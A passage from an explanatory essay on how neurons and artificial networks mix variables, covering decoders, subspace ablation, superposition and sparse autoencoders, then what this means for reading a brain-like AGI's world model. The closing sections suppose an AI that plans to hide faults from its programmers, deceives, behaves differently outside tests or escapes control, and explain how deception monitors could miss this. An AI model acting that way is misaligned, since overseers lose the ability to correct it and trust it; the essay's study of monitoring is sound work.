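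A better argument for studying single neurons comes from a pair of codes with similar geometry but different cells. Whittington and Dorrell point out that, in principal component analysis of activity recorded in one arena, grid cells look much like place cells, which fire in particular places. The individual cells are clearly different, and this difference led researchers to propose separate roles for the two types. But Whittington and Dorrell concede that recordings from several arenas would distinguish the populations without reference to single cells.

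### Predictions that separate these accounts

The energy theory, random wiring and the flexible-readout argument can all be partly right, but they predict different results when experimenters change the task.

| Change or measurement | Energy and range | Random wiring alone | Flexible readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove combinations in which both variables are extreme | Pure cells start to mix | No change | No change if the task is otherwise the same |
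| Remove combinations from the middle of the range | Little change | No change | No change if the task is otherwise the same |
| Reward an exclusive-or of the variables | More mixing only where a readout needs it | No change | More nonlinear mixing |
| Train on freely varying variables with a linear readout | Less mixing | No change | No pressure for more mixing |
| Plot each neuron's weights for the variables | Clusters along the axes | A cloud without groups | Varied combinations |

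None of these columns fits the existing data completely. In the monkeys that learned to predict reward from colour and shape, selectivity resembled a random mixture at first but changed with learning, so random wiring may describe selectivity before training but not after it. Pure cells became more common when monkeys learned to remember shapes, as the energy theory would predict. Nonlinear mixing became more common when they learned to remember locations, which is easier to explain by what was required for the readout.

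The mouse survey also fits poorly with the simulations of deep networks. Mixing decreased towards the output in the simulations, but the clearest groups in mice were in primary sensory areas. The comparison is loose because the survey tested for groups rather than pure cells, and because higher cortex isn't the brain's last layer before movement.

Whittington and colleagues suggest that the amount of training also matters. After months of practice on a few trial types, an animal can give each type its own pattern of activity, which makes neurons look mixed. An animal that has to handle new combinations of variables would do better to keep them separate. If so, the same monkeys' neurons should be less mixed when experimenters keep introducing new combinations than when they repeat a small fixed set.

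The most direct test of the range theory would be to train two groups of monkeys to report the size and brightness of objects. One group would never see objects that are extreme in both, and the other would never see an equal number of combinations from the middle of the range. Experimenters could adjust how often each remaining object appeared so that size and brightness were equally correlated in both groups. If the range theory is right, neurons should mix size and brightness more in the group that never saw the extreme combinations. If the wiring is random, the two groups should not differ.

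## How can an outside reader recover a variable from each kind of code?

Suppose someone can record every unit in a system, whether a patch of cortex or an artificial network, and wants to know the value of one variable inside it, such as which rule is in force. The right procedure depends on how the system arranges that variable in activity space, which the reader usually doesn't know in advance. Five procedures cover most current practice:

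- **Labelling single units.** The reader shows the system many inputs, sees which ones make each unit fire, and gives the unit a name.
- **A linear decoder.** The reader collects examples in which the variable's value is known and fits a weighted sum of the units to it.
- **A linear decoder tested on unseen conditions.** This is the test of cross-condition generalization.
- **A learned rotation or linear map.** The reader searches for new axes for the whole activity space, so that one block of coordinates carries one variable and a separate block carries another.
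- **Sparse dictionary learning.** A second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the activity from a long list of directions, with only a few active at a time. The reader names the directions afterwards.

| Procedure | Labels needed | Pure neurons | Rotated directions | One neuron per condition | More features than dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units | A name for each unit | Works | Fails | Finds conditions | Fails |
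| Linear decoder | The variable's value in each example | Works | Works | Works | Works with errors |
| Decoder on unseen conditions | The same, plus the other variables' values | Works | Works | Fails | Depends on the overlap |
| Rotation or linear map | Task answers, or pairs of examples that match in only one variable | Works | Works | Works, but for any grouping | Separates a few variables at best |
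| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, names afterwards | Works if variables are rarely active | Works if variables are rarely active | Finds conditions | Works in some tests |

Labelling units takes the least effort of any procedure when it works, and it made it possible to reconstruct faces from 12 neurons. But a label is only as reliable as the inputs used to assign it. Researchers had thought that the cells in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* encoded identity, but the paper reports that local features drive their responses.

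### Why a good decoder proves little

A linear decoder needs no assumption about single units, but in a high-dimensional code it can fit even arbitrary labels. A layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 units. Unless the layer's activity patterns line up in some special way, a linear decoder can split any 2,305 patterns into any two groups. If someone labeled 2,000 sentences by coin toss, a linear decoder could still reproduce the labels.

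Testing the decoder on new trials of the same conditions only partly solves this. It rules out decoders that have fitted noise, but a decoder for a random grouping of conditions also passes as long as each condition evokes a stable pattern. In Bernardi and colleagues' digit network, for example, a linear decoder could read all 35 equal splits of the digits 1 to 8, though the network had to report only two of them. A reader who tried only "prime or not prime" (2, 3, 5 and 7 against the rest) would have succeeded and might have concluded that the network had learned which digits are prime. Running the same decoder on random groupings of the conditions can help detect this problem. If it does about as well on those, its success is very little evidence that the network represents the chosen variable in particular.

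Testing a decoder on conditions it wasn't trained on removes most of these false positives, because a random grouping gives the decoder no basis for classifying the conditions left out. But the test also rejects some variables that the system uses. In Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys, context failed the test in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex just when the animals needed to use the context to choose an action.

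Overlap between two variables' directions can have the same effect. Suppose one neuron in the lever task fires at *a* + *b* and another at *b*, where *a* is the picture and *b* the rule. Changing the picture changes the activity in the same way under both rules. But a picture decoder trained under rule 0 uses only the first neuron, with a threshold of 0.5. Under rule 1, that neuron fires at 1 for the key and 2 for the cup, so the decoder classifies both as "cup". A decoder trained on all four conditions would subtract the second neuron's activity from the first's and classify them all correctly.

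Passing the test doesn't show that the system uses the variable either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a feature on a scale that runs from its presence in the activity to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful decoder supports a claim near the lower end, that the feature is present. To support a claim near the upper end, the reader has to change the feature and measure the effect on the system's behaviour.

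### Erasing an axis that decodes well

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, give an example of a variable that a reader can decode along an axis the network doesn't need. They trained ten recurrent networks on a task previously used with monkeys. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a context signal indicates which one to report.

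Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single axis in activity space that best predicted each variable. The motion axis explained 77 per cent of the variance, the colour axis 76 per cent, and the context axis more than 99.9 per cent. The motion and colour axes were nearly at right angles to each other. Removing the activity along any one of the three axes at every time step while the network ran changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

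The result for context is the most instructive. No network can do this task without using the context, so the null result can't mean that the context went unused. The context signal arrives as a fresh input at every step, so it could affect how the units combine the evidence before the next erasure. For motion and colour, Saha and colleagues conclude that the necessary computation is spread over more than one dimension. They also fitted the axes to activity at the end of the stimulus but erased them throughout, so a simpler factor may be that the useful direction changes over time. A failed ablation therefore shows that the system can do the task without that particular direction, but not that it can do the task without the variable.

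### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues' main method looks for whole subspaces instead of single axes. It multiplies the activity of all units by a matrix *Q* and divides the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and a remainder. What *Q* may do defines the level:

1. At the unit level, *Q* can only reorder the units, so each function must have its own units.
2. At the orthogonal level, *Q* can rotate the activity space.
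3. At the linear level, *Q* can be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others.

Each level includes the one before. The two-neuron example with rates *a* + *b* and *b* shows why the third level is useful. A rotation keeps the picture's direction and the rule's direction 45 degrees apart, but a linear map can make them perpendicular by subtracting the second neuron's rate from the first's.

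To train *Q* for two tasks, the researchers fit a linear readout to each block and adjust everything until each block is enough to give the right answers in its task. This alone would be more decoding, so they then run the network on new trials and set one block to zero at every step. If the decomposition has found separate machinery, erasing block A should harm task A and spare task B, and erasing block B should do the reverse. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation when they find it in patients with brain damage. Saha and colleagues measure it with an index:

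index = (smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

The index is zero if the result is negative. In the motion and colour networks, accuracy on both tasks was 87.2 per cent before any ablation. Erasing the motion block with a linear map reduced motion accuracy to 50.8 per cent and colour accuracy to 83.6 per cent. Erasing the colour block reduced colour accuracy to 55.8 per cent and motion accuracy to 84.6 per cent. The intended drops are therefore 0.364 and 0.314, and the larger unintended drop is 0.036, which gives an index of 0.28. The index approaches 1 in the ideal case, but guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy in this task, so the most one could expect here is about 0.37. Reordering or rotating the units gave an index near zero.

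The more striking comparison used networks of 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another, report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is always positive, like a firing rate. Others used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1.

| Activation function | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
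|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, the researchers first sorted units by how much their activity varied in each task, and erasing the most specialised units did as much unintended harm as intended. A search for a better assignment of units reached only 0.08. Someone who examined units one at a time would have concluded that the two tasks shared everything, yet a rotation separated them fairly well. (The linear map's slightly lower score in the softplus networks must come from imperfect training, because every rotation is also a linear map.)

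The difference between the two activation functions fits the idea that non-negative rates discourage rotation, although Saha and colleagues don't describe an energy penalty, which that theory also requires. The difference suggests that labelling units is more likely to work in systems whose activity can't go below zero, but the evidence from monkey prefrontal cortex shows that non-negative activity is far from a guarantee that it will.

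These figures apply only to two tasks that share no computation. When one task was the other with an added delay, or used the same comparison with an added context cue, the index never exceeded about 0.05 in either kind of network, even with the most favourable linear map. That makes the positive result more believable, since the method evidently can't separate every pair of tasks. Two controls in the motion and colour networks also support it. Random maps that stretched the space just as much gave an index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.010. But the low index for related tasks also means that the method finds separate parts only where a system has them. Erasing the remainder block lowered accuracy in both tasks to about 72 per cent, so even motion and colour depended on something besides their own blocks.

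Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image networks and syntax from meaning in language models. Their abstract describes these as dissociations under ablation, but the tests used retrieval. For example, they found each image's nearest neighbours within the style block and counted how many had the same style. In the image network Swin-Base, these neighbours matched the image's style 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block when *Q* could only reorder units, 7.2 times as often after a rotation and 16.1 times as often after a linear map. These results show that the information is in separate coordinates, but not that the network uses it that way. Some of the linear maps also stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, so they may have amplified faint signals that later layers ignore. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests should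 come next.

The method also can't discover a variable that nobody thought of. The reader must name both functions in advance and supply either the right answers or pairs of examples that match in one respect and differ in the other.

### When there are more features than dimensions

All the codes so far have had enough dimensions to give each variable a direction of its own. In superposition, a system represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. (A feature here is any property that a direction stands for, such as "mentions a dog".)

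Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, a readout along its direction gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the negative values and leaves exactly the right answer. If two features are active, their readouts fall to 0.5 each. If all three are active, the directions cancel, the neurons are at their baseline, and every readout is zero. (Since the directions include negative components, real neurons would need a baseline above zero.)

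Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the usual case as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

Suppose one neuron carries the difference between two rarely active features, *f*₁ − *f*₂. Positive activity nearly always means the first feature is active, and negative activity the second, so a decoder with a threshold can recover both almost perfectly. But as Shi, Li and colleagues explain, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear probe can therefore make a feature look weak or noisy when the only problem is interference from other features.

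It's easy to confuse superposition with the other ways in which units mix variables:

- Rotation mixes variables in every neuron without any overlap between their directions. The turned square has two variables in two dimensions, so it isn't superposition.
- Nonlinear mixing gives a few variables more dimensions than they need. The tetrahedron uses three dimensions for two variables, which is the opposite of superposition.

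A unit that responds to several unrelated things is poor evidence for superposition. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) trained networks with fewer features than neurons, and their neurons still responded to several features each.

The primate experiments can't show whether cortex uses superposition, because they tested only a handful of variables and recorded hundreds of neurons. Recording too few cells may also make features appear to overlap. Two features might have perpendicular directions across millions of neurons, but in a random sample of 159 neurons the cosine between them would typically be about ±0.08, and at most 159 features could be mutually perpendicular.

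### What sparse autoencoders recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024 and applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the standard design. An encoder maps the activity **x** to a much larger set of units **z** and sets negative values to zero. A decoder rebuilds the activity as **x̂**, a sum of learned directions weighted by **z**. Training minimises

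‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ|*z*_j|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity, and the second is a penalty that keeps most of the units at zero.

The penalty relies on the true features being rarely active, and it can mislead when they aren't. In the lever task, one picture and one rule always apply. An SAE could learn four directions from the centre of the square, one for the key, one for the cup and one for each rule. Every condition would then activate two units at 0.5, giving a penalty of 1. The SAE could instead learn one direction for each of the four conditions. Every condition would then activate a single unit at 0.71, giving a penalty of 0.71. Both versions rebuild the activity perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty, so the SAE would replace two separate variables with four conditions. No SAE has enough units to do this for every combination of many variables, so the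 danger is greatest for a few that are always present, such as the current rule or goal.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised method based on reconstructing the activity can reliably separate features that always appear together.

SAEs have had some success in small language models, where they found directions for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers have since scaled the method up to very large models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends it to vision networks and treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by intervening on it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which SAE features helped to find and remove a bias in a classifier.

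Kantamneni and colleagues' own results are mostly negative. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline came from a front page, and trained decoders on the activity of the language model Gemma-2-9B, some using the model's own units and others using a selection of SAE units. When they added the SAE decoders to a set of ordinary methods and chose among them by performance on validation data, average accuracy fell slightly. Adding them gave no average improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. When the kind of text changed, for instance through translation, the SAE decoders often did worse than ordinary ones.

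So a reader who can name a variable and label examples of it should probably start with an ordinary decoder. But the comparison leaves out the main attraction of SAEs, that they might reveal variables nobody has labeled. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports slightly more hopeful results for SAEs on new data. Its decoders for whether a question could be answered were about 90 per cent accurate on familiar data, compared with 80 per cent for the best SAE features, and both could fail on unfamiliar data. Some SAE features generalized well to unfamiliar data, but the standard way of choosing features missed them.

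Testing whether SAEs recover the right features requires data whose true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

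This is a hard test, because 100 dimensions aren't many for 20 active features out of 3,200, but TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common. Under the same condition, another type recovered only 3, even though it explained about two-thirds of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore almost no evidence that the directions are right, and the rare features that a safety researcher might care about most are the most likely to be missing.

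Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values. These scored about as well as ordinary SAEs on how interpretable their features seemed (0.87 against 0.90), on decoding from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). This casts doubt on the scores, but it is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may appear. In one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. A random start in 2,304 dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to any given real feature, so the trained direction could still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature.

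*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises the same doubt about scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that SAEs can function alike without containing the same features. In the face-patch work, the β-VAEs whose units reappeared across random starts also matched neurons best, so poor reproducibility is a reason to doubt an SAE's features.

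### Sparse dictionaries and the brain

The idea behind SAEs comes partly from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that sparse coding could explain the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (the patterns of light those cells respond to). In their account, the cells themselves are the sparse units, so a reader of that area might not need a further dictionary.

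*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to relate vision networks to brain activity, and *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) tries to make transformers trained on neural recordings easier to interpret. Both approaches are worth pursuing, but a feature found inside a model of the brain initially describes only the model. It becomes evidence about cortex only if it predicts something new about the cells.

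It is hard to train an SAE directly on recorded neurons because there is too little data. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with 32 SAE units for each unit of the model. At the same ratio, the 159 face cells that Higgins and colleagues analysed would need 5,088 SAE units. The monkeys saw only 2,100 photographs, so the SAE could give each photograph its own unit.

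### Stimulating and silencing primate cortex

Neuroscientists can't yet erase a chosen subspace in a monkey, as Saha and colleagues did in a network, but they can excite or silence a small piece of tissue. In principle, exciting the right cells would reveal whether a code is axis-aligned. In population 1 of the lever task, raising the picture neuron's rate pushes the animal towards seeing the cup without affecting the rule. In population 2, adding 0.71 to neuron 1 pushes the activity halfway towards the cup and halfway towards rule 1.

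The closest thing to a clean one-variable result concerns gloss, or how shiny a surface looks. In *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons*, two monkeys judged gloss while weak currents excited sites in the inferotemporal cortex, some of which contained gloss-selective cells. Nearly all the significant effects were horizontal shifts of the curve relating the animal's choices to the actual gloss, meaning that the monkey chose as if the surface had become glossier or duller by a fixed amount, without becoming worse at telling surfaces apart. We'd expect this if the current moved activity along a direction the animal uses to judge gloss. But the monkeys judged only gloss in those trials, so the current might also have changed how they saw shape or colour.

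Experiments that tested more kinds of image found messier effects. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017, *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*) stimulated face patches in macaques. This strongly distorted the animals' perception of faces, provided the electrode was near the centre of a patch. It didn't change their perception of many other objects, but it did change their perception of some that could pass for a face, such as apples and cartoon houses, and of certain objects that didn't activate the patch at all. A reader who labelled the patch only from its responses would have missed that last effect.

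Stimulating a body patch had even less predictable effects. According to *It is not just the category*, stimulation changed how macaques classified both bodies and inanimate objects, and the effect depended on where the animal had to look to answer. The current may have spread to cells or fibres with other roles, so this is only weak evidence that the body cells themselves use mixed coding.

Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, found a way to picture how brain stimulation alters what a monkey sees. They used light to excite about a cubic millimetre of inferotemporal cortex in two macaques trained to report the stimulation. On every trial, the picture on the screen also changed briefly. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted these changes to make the monkeys report stimulation when there had been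 none. Ordinary changes led to false reports on about 3 to 6 per cent of trials, while the final images did so on at least 60 per cent. Repeating the procedure with the same site and starting picture produced a similar image.

The size and nature of the effect depended heavily on the picture the monkey was looking at, as well as on the site and the strength of the light. This suggests that a single label for a site will often be a poor guide to what its activity does, since we might expect a site that added a fixed amount of one nameable feature to cause the same change in every picture. The variation doesn't prove mixing, because a change in something like roundness would look different on a dog and on a car, and a cubic millimetre contains many thousands of neurons.

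Silencing instead tests whether the animal needs the tissue. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* reports that monkeys became worse at finding faces after an injection of muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, into face patch ML on one side of the brain. The deficit was specific to faces and appeared only when the injection hit the patch. In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces*, silencing the middle face patch changed where two macaques looked on a face.

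*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* found that stimulating some face-selective sites in human patients distorted how they saw a face in front of them, while sham stimulation did not. The researchers call this part of their study anecdotal because they couldn't control it as tightly as an experiment in monkeys.

Together these experiments make it very likely that primates use face-patch activity to see faces, but they don't show which variables in that activity matter. Silencing ML removes every facial feature the patch carries, whether each feature has its own cells or all of them are encoded as directions across the whole patch, so the deficit would be the same under either kind of code.

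## What does this imply for reading the world model of a brain-like AGI?

Experiments on living cortex can seldom isolate a single variable. Engineers could record and alter a machine far more freely, even one that learned much as the cortex does. But people who work on AI safety disagree about whether engineers could then make sense of its world model.

### A learned model and a written reward

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026), the second post in his series on brain-like AGI. The larger part, over 90 per cent of the brain's volume, includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He thinks it learns from scratch, meaning that its learning rules and large-scale wiring plan are innate, but its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones.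 The smaller part, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth and supplies innate drives such as hunger and pain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* says this division offers new insight into how the brain trains itself.

In a brain-like AGI, the first part would learn the world model and programmers would write the second. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they like. They could read that code because they wrote it. But the goals they care about, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, involve concepts that exist only in the learned part, without labels. Early in training, the system may not have those concepts at all. Evolution likewise couldn't directly reward the idea of having many descendants, because the genome doesn't specify which neurons will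 represent that idea.

Programmers would also want to read the model to check the system's plans. At present they train an agent, watch what it does, and change something if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to treat their corrections as an obstacle, because it might then plan to hide that anything is wrong. If programmers could find a variable for whether a plan involves deceiving someone, they would have evidence that didn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

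Byrnes admits he can't tell how many neuroscientists share his view of the cortex. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably reject it, because they think the cortex contains innate modules for particular kinds of thinking. If they are right, some variables may have predictable locations in a brain, and perhaps in a machine modelled on it. Byrnes also counts the hippocampus as cortex and thinks its simpler layers run a variant of the neocortex's algorithm, partly because one kind of tissue changes gradually into the other. On that view, the abstract formats in monkey and human hippocampus are better evidence about the neocortex than the difference in layers would suggest.

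### Why Byrnes expects reading to be hard

Byrnes supports interpretability research but warns against relying on it. His first reason is that people may never understand some entries in a world model. His example is a charismatic salesperson, who uses thousands of learned rules of thumb that are hard to put into words. The face-patch work gives this some support, since people often disagreed about what to call the latent units, and facial features should be easier to name than sales technique.

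His second reason is the number of entries. If we invent figures of ten million entries and ten minutes to read each, reading them all would take one person about 830 working years, or a thousand people ten months. That is expensive but possible, and software could do part of the work. A reader who only wanted to know about deception could skip most of the entries. So the number of entries alone doesn't seem decisive.

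The third and more serious reason is that the system would keep learning as it ran, so its concepts would change and it would add new ones. Something like this happened as Wójcik and colleagues' monkeys learned to predict rewards. A reader with only a decoder for colour would have gradually lost track of what the monkey was representing. The researchers knew to look for the exclusive-or because they had designed the task, but people reading an AGI would not know in advance which concepts to look for if it had worked them out for itself.

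Finally, a firm that kept pausing its system to reanalyse it might lose to a careless competitor running 100,000 AGIs at full speed. Evidence about the cortex can't settle that. Byrnes also doesn't think it matters much whether a brain-like AGI would be easier to read than a language model, because all four problems would remain either way.

Byrnes's account of the brain adds a difficulty beyond the four he lists. Many areas of the neocortex, as well as the hippocampus and cerebellum, contain huge numbers of small neurons called granule cells. Byrnes thinks these combine their inputs nonlinearly and, at a local scale, randomly, and that later cells learn which combinations are useful. If an AGI copied this arrangement, a whole layer of its units would be nonlinearly mixed by design. Two systems with different random wiring would also have different units in that layer, so labels from one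 wouldn't transfer to the other. But Byrnes suspects the brain does this because biological neurons, unlike artificial networks, can't easily train several layers at once, so engineers might leave the random layer out.

### The case that concepts share a format

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay from early 2023, takes the opposite view. It argues that people could learn to read an advanced AI's entire world model, and that this would be enough to align the system even if its plans and values stayed opaque. For example, they could keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, using concepts found in the model to specify the decision-maker's goal.

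The essay's optimism rests partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that efficient concepts depend mostly on the world, not on the mind that learns them. For example, all trees have a lot in common, so any learner that has to predict trees benefits from storing what they share. If the hypothesis is right, different AIs should learn much the same concepts, and people should be able to understand those concepts.

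The other argument is about how the parts of a mind communicate. Suppose an AI plays chess against someone while arguing with them. A heated argument may distract the person from the game, so the AI needs to connect what it knows about the argument with what it knows about the chess. More generally, any fact might turn out to matter to a plan, so the planner needs access to all of them, as do the system's learned habits. The author expects concepts used by so many parts of the system to have a consistent and stable format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole world model at once.

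Both arguments have some evidence behind them. Khosla and colleagues found that individual brains and artificial networks share some of their axes, as we'd expect if learners converge. Locatello and colleagues proved that data alone can't guarantee convergence, but a brain-like AGI would also have some of the brain's built-in biases, which makes convergence with human concepts more likely. The argument about communication resembles the explanation for why networks that learn many related tasks develop abstract formats, which is that representing a variable along a consistent direction helps when several readouts use it.

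However, even if every variable had its own fixed direction, we wouldn't know which direction stood for deception. Bernardi and colleagues could find the direction for context because they controlled the context and could label every trial. Formats may also be unstable. In the same monkeys, context lost its abstract format in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex just when the animals had to use it. So the argument about a shared format gives us reason to hope that labels will generalize, but we would still need them.

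One reader of the essay replied that a model can divide the same world in several ways. For example, the essay says that grouping people by ethnicity, profession or politics produces useful concepts that can't be recovered from the other groupings. A model might therefore contain several rough matches for one human concept and none for another, depending on its training. Another reader noted that we could expect to understand a concept only if it is natural, the AI devotes enough capacity to learning it faithfully, and people can grasp it, which seems likely for trees and dogs. A third was confident about chairs but not about human values. The essay's author replied that complicated concepts can be learnable too, and that an AI might have a clearer concept of doing what a person means than of human values.

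An AGI's concept of deception would probably match ours less closely than its concept of a chair, but more closely than its concept of human values. Any system that predicts people has a use for the concept, which makes a match more likely. But lying, bluffing at cards, tactful silence and staging a surprise party differ in ways that matter to us, and the system might group them differently. It would also need the concept to understand people's lies, so finding it active wouldn't show that the system was planning to lie.

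### Looking for deception in each kind of code

Suppose the system believes a claim is either true or false, and its plan would leave a listener believing the claim is either true or false. If we ignore honest mistakes, the plan is deceptive when the two beliefs differ. Deception is then an exclusive-or of two simpler variables, like the correct response in the lever task.

If the code is axis-aligned, one unit might follow the system's belief and another the belief it expects the listener to form. We could find these units by inspecting them one by one, though we would still have to work out what each stood for. But if the code contained only such pure units, no unit would follow deception itself, which is a mismatch between the two beliefs. No linear decoder could read it either, because the four combinations of beliefs would form a flat square with the two mismatches at opposite corners.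 We would have to read both variables and compare them. If the system had also computed the mismatch for its own use, it would have a nonlinearly mixed unit that we could read directly, so its code could be easier to monitor than one with only pure units.

If the code is factorized but rotated, no single unit is much help, and we'd need labelled examples or interventions to find the directions. Byrnes suggests something like this later in his series. Programmers would label many videos, train a predictor for each of perhaps 30,000 dictionary words, and use the predictors' outputs to monitor the system's thoughts. He calls one problem with this the first-person problem. A video of Alice deceiving Bob shows someone else's deception, but we want to detect the system deceiving us.

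Neuroscientists would call this a test of cross-condition generalization. It tests whether a decoder trained on other people's deception still works when the system itself is deceiving. The monkey results don't allow a confident answer, because decoders for context generalized fairly well in the anterior cingulate cortex, but decoders for reach direction did much worse in the motor cortex when the target circled the other way.

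We could label the system's own actions instead, but we could only label the lies we caught. Byrnes points out that such labels don't distinguish saying something dishonest from being caught saying it.

If the code is nonlinearly mixed, a decoder that works in testing can fail badly elsewhere. In the three-neuron population with a strong *ab* neuron, let *a* be 1 if a plan is deceptive and *b* be 1 if the system is in a test. A decoder trained only in tests relies mainly on the *ab* neuron. Outside tests that neuron is silent, so the decoder classifies every deceptive plan as honest, with no sign of the error.

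Training on examples from both situations would solve the problem, since the first neuron alone would then be enough. But programmers can't safely collect examples from every situation that matters. For example, they might badly want to know what the system would plan if it had a real chance to escape their control, but they would try never to create that situation.

### How far the animal experiments reach

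The monkey experiments tested very few variables. The two-object task and the hidden-context task each had three. Three yes-or-no variables give 8 conditions, so researchers can test whether a decoder generalizes between all of them. Thirty give over a billion, and any practical test would cover a tiny fraction. A world model would have far more than 30 variables, and its code might look factorized for the few we tested but not for the rest.

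The experimenters also chose which variables to study. The β-VAE found its own variables, but only from a narrow set of face photographs. Qi and colleagues did not train their monkeys on a task, but they still analysed only two variables. The monkeys' social state was the closest any of these studies came to social reasoning. None of the recordings shows how a brain represents a plan to give someone a false belief.

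Long training could also bias the results, since a practised animal can develop activity patterns specific to each condition. An AGI would often use its model in situations it had never met. This might make its code less mixed than a trained monkey's, if Whittington and colleagues are right that new combinations favour separate variables. But the code might be more mixed if the AGI needed many new combinations of variables at short notice. We can't tell from the animal experiments which effect would be stronger.

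### What engineers could do that neuroscientists can't

Engineers could record every unit of an AGI at once, so unlike Rigotti and colleagues, they would not need to combine sessions, resample neurons or guess how shared fluctuations affect a decoder. They could check directly whether the units line up with variables better than random rotations of the units do.

Engineers could also save the system's state and run the same moment again with one thing changed. A monkey is never in exactly the same state twice, and its neurons respond differently each time it sees the same picture. If the system learns as it runs, engineers would have to restore its connection weights as well as its activity, which they could do with a copy. They could then show one copy a listener who knows the truth, show another copy a listener who doesn't, and see exactly which units differ.

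The ability to intervene freely may matter most. A weak current in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex affects many cells at once, while an engineer could shift an AGI's activity along a single direction and see how its plan changed. Saha and colleagues have already made similar interventions in small networks by erasing chosen subspaces. Such tests could show whether the system uses the variable that a decoder reads, which is one of the hardest things to establish in an animal.

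This access would also make it easier to keep up with a changing model, but checking would still take time. Suppose a firm wants to recheck a thousand variables with 200 labelled examples each, and the system takes one second per example. One full check takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. If the firm ran 100,000 identical copies, it could split the check among a thousand of them and finish in under four minutes. But copies that learn from different experiences gradually become different systems, and each would need its own check. A monthly check would take nearly 8 per cent of every copy's time. These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that Byrnes's worries about continual learning and competition reinforce each other. The checks would also miss any concept that nobody had yet thought to label.

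Language models are the closest test we have of how much full access helps, because engineers can already record and change all their activity. They aren't brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense; he attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation learning and considers them a profoundly different class of algorithm. Full access has helped, but it hasn't made them easy to read. Ordinary decoders can pick out many properties that people have labelled, while sparse autoencoders have a mixed record at finding properties that people haven't. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model's memory to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention it when the subject was Rome. So the model seems to have had no single place for its facts about Rome, contrary to what the argument about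 shared formats predicts. The essay suggests that a unified model may form only in more capable systems, or that researchers haven't yet found the one that's there. Either is possible, and the experiment used models several generations old, but for now the result counts against the argument.

### Could designers make the model readable?

Engineers choose a system's architecture and training, so they could try to make its internal code readable from the start. Based on the baseline-cost theory, they could use units whose activity can't go below zero and penalize both activity and large weights, an approach that worked in small networks. Nobody seems to have tried this on anything like a brain-like AGI, so expecting it to work there means extrapolating from much smaller systems.

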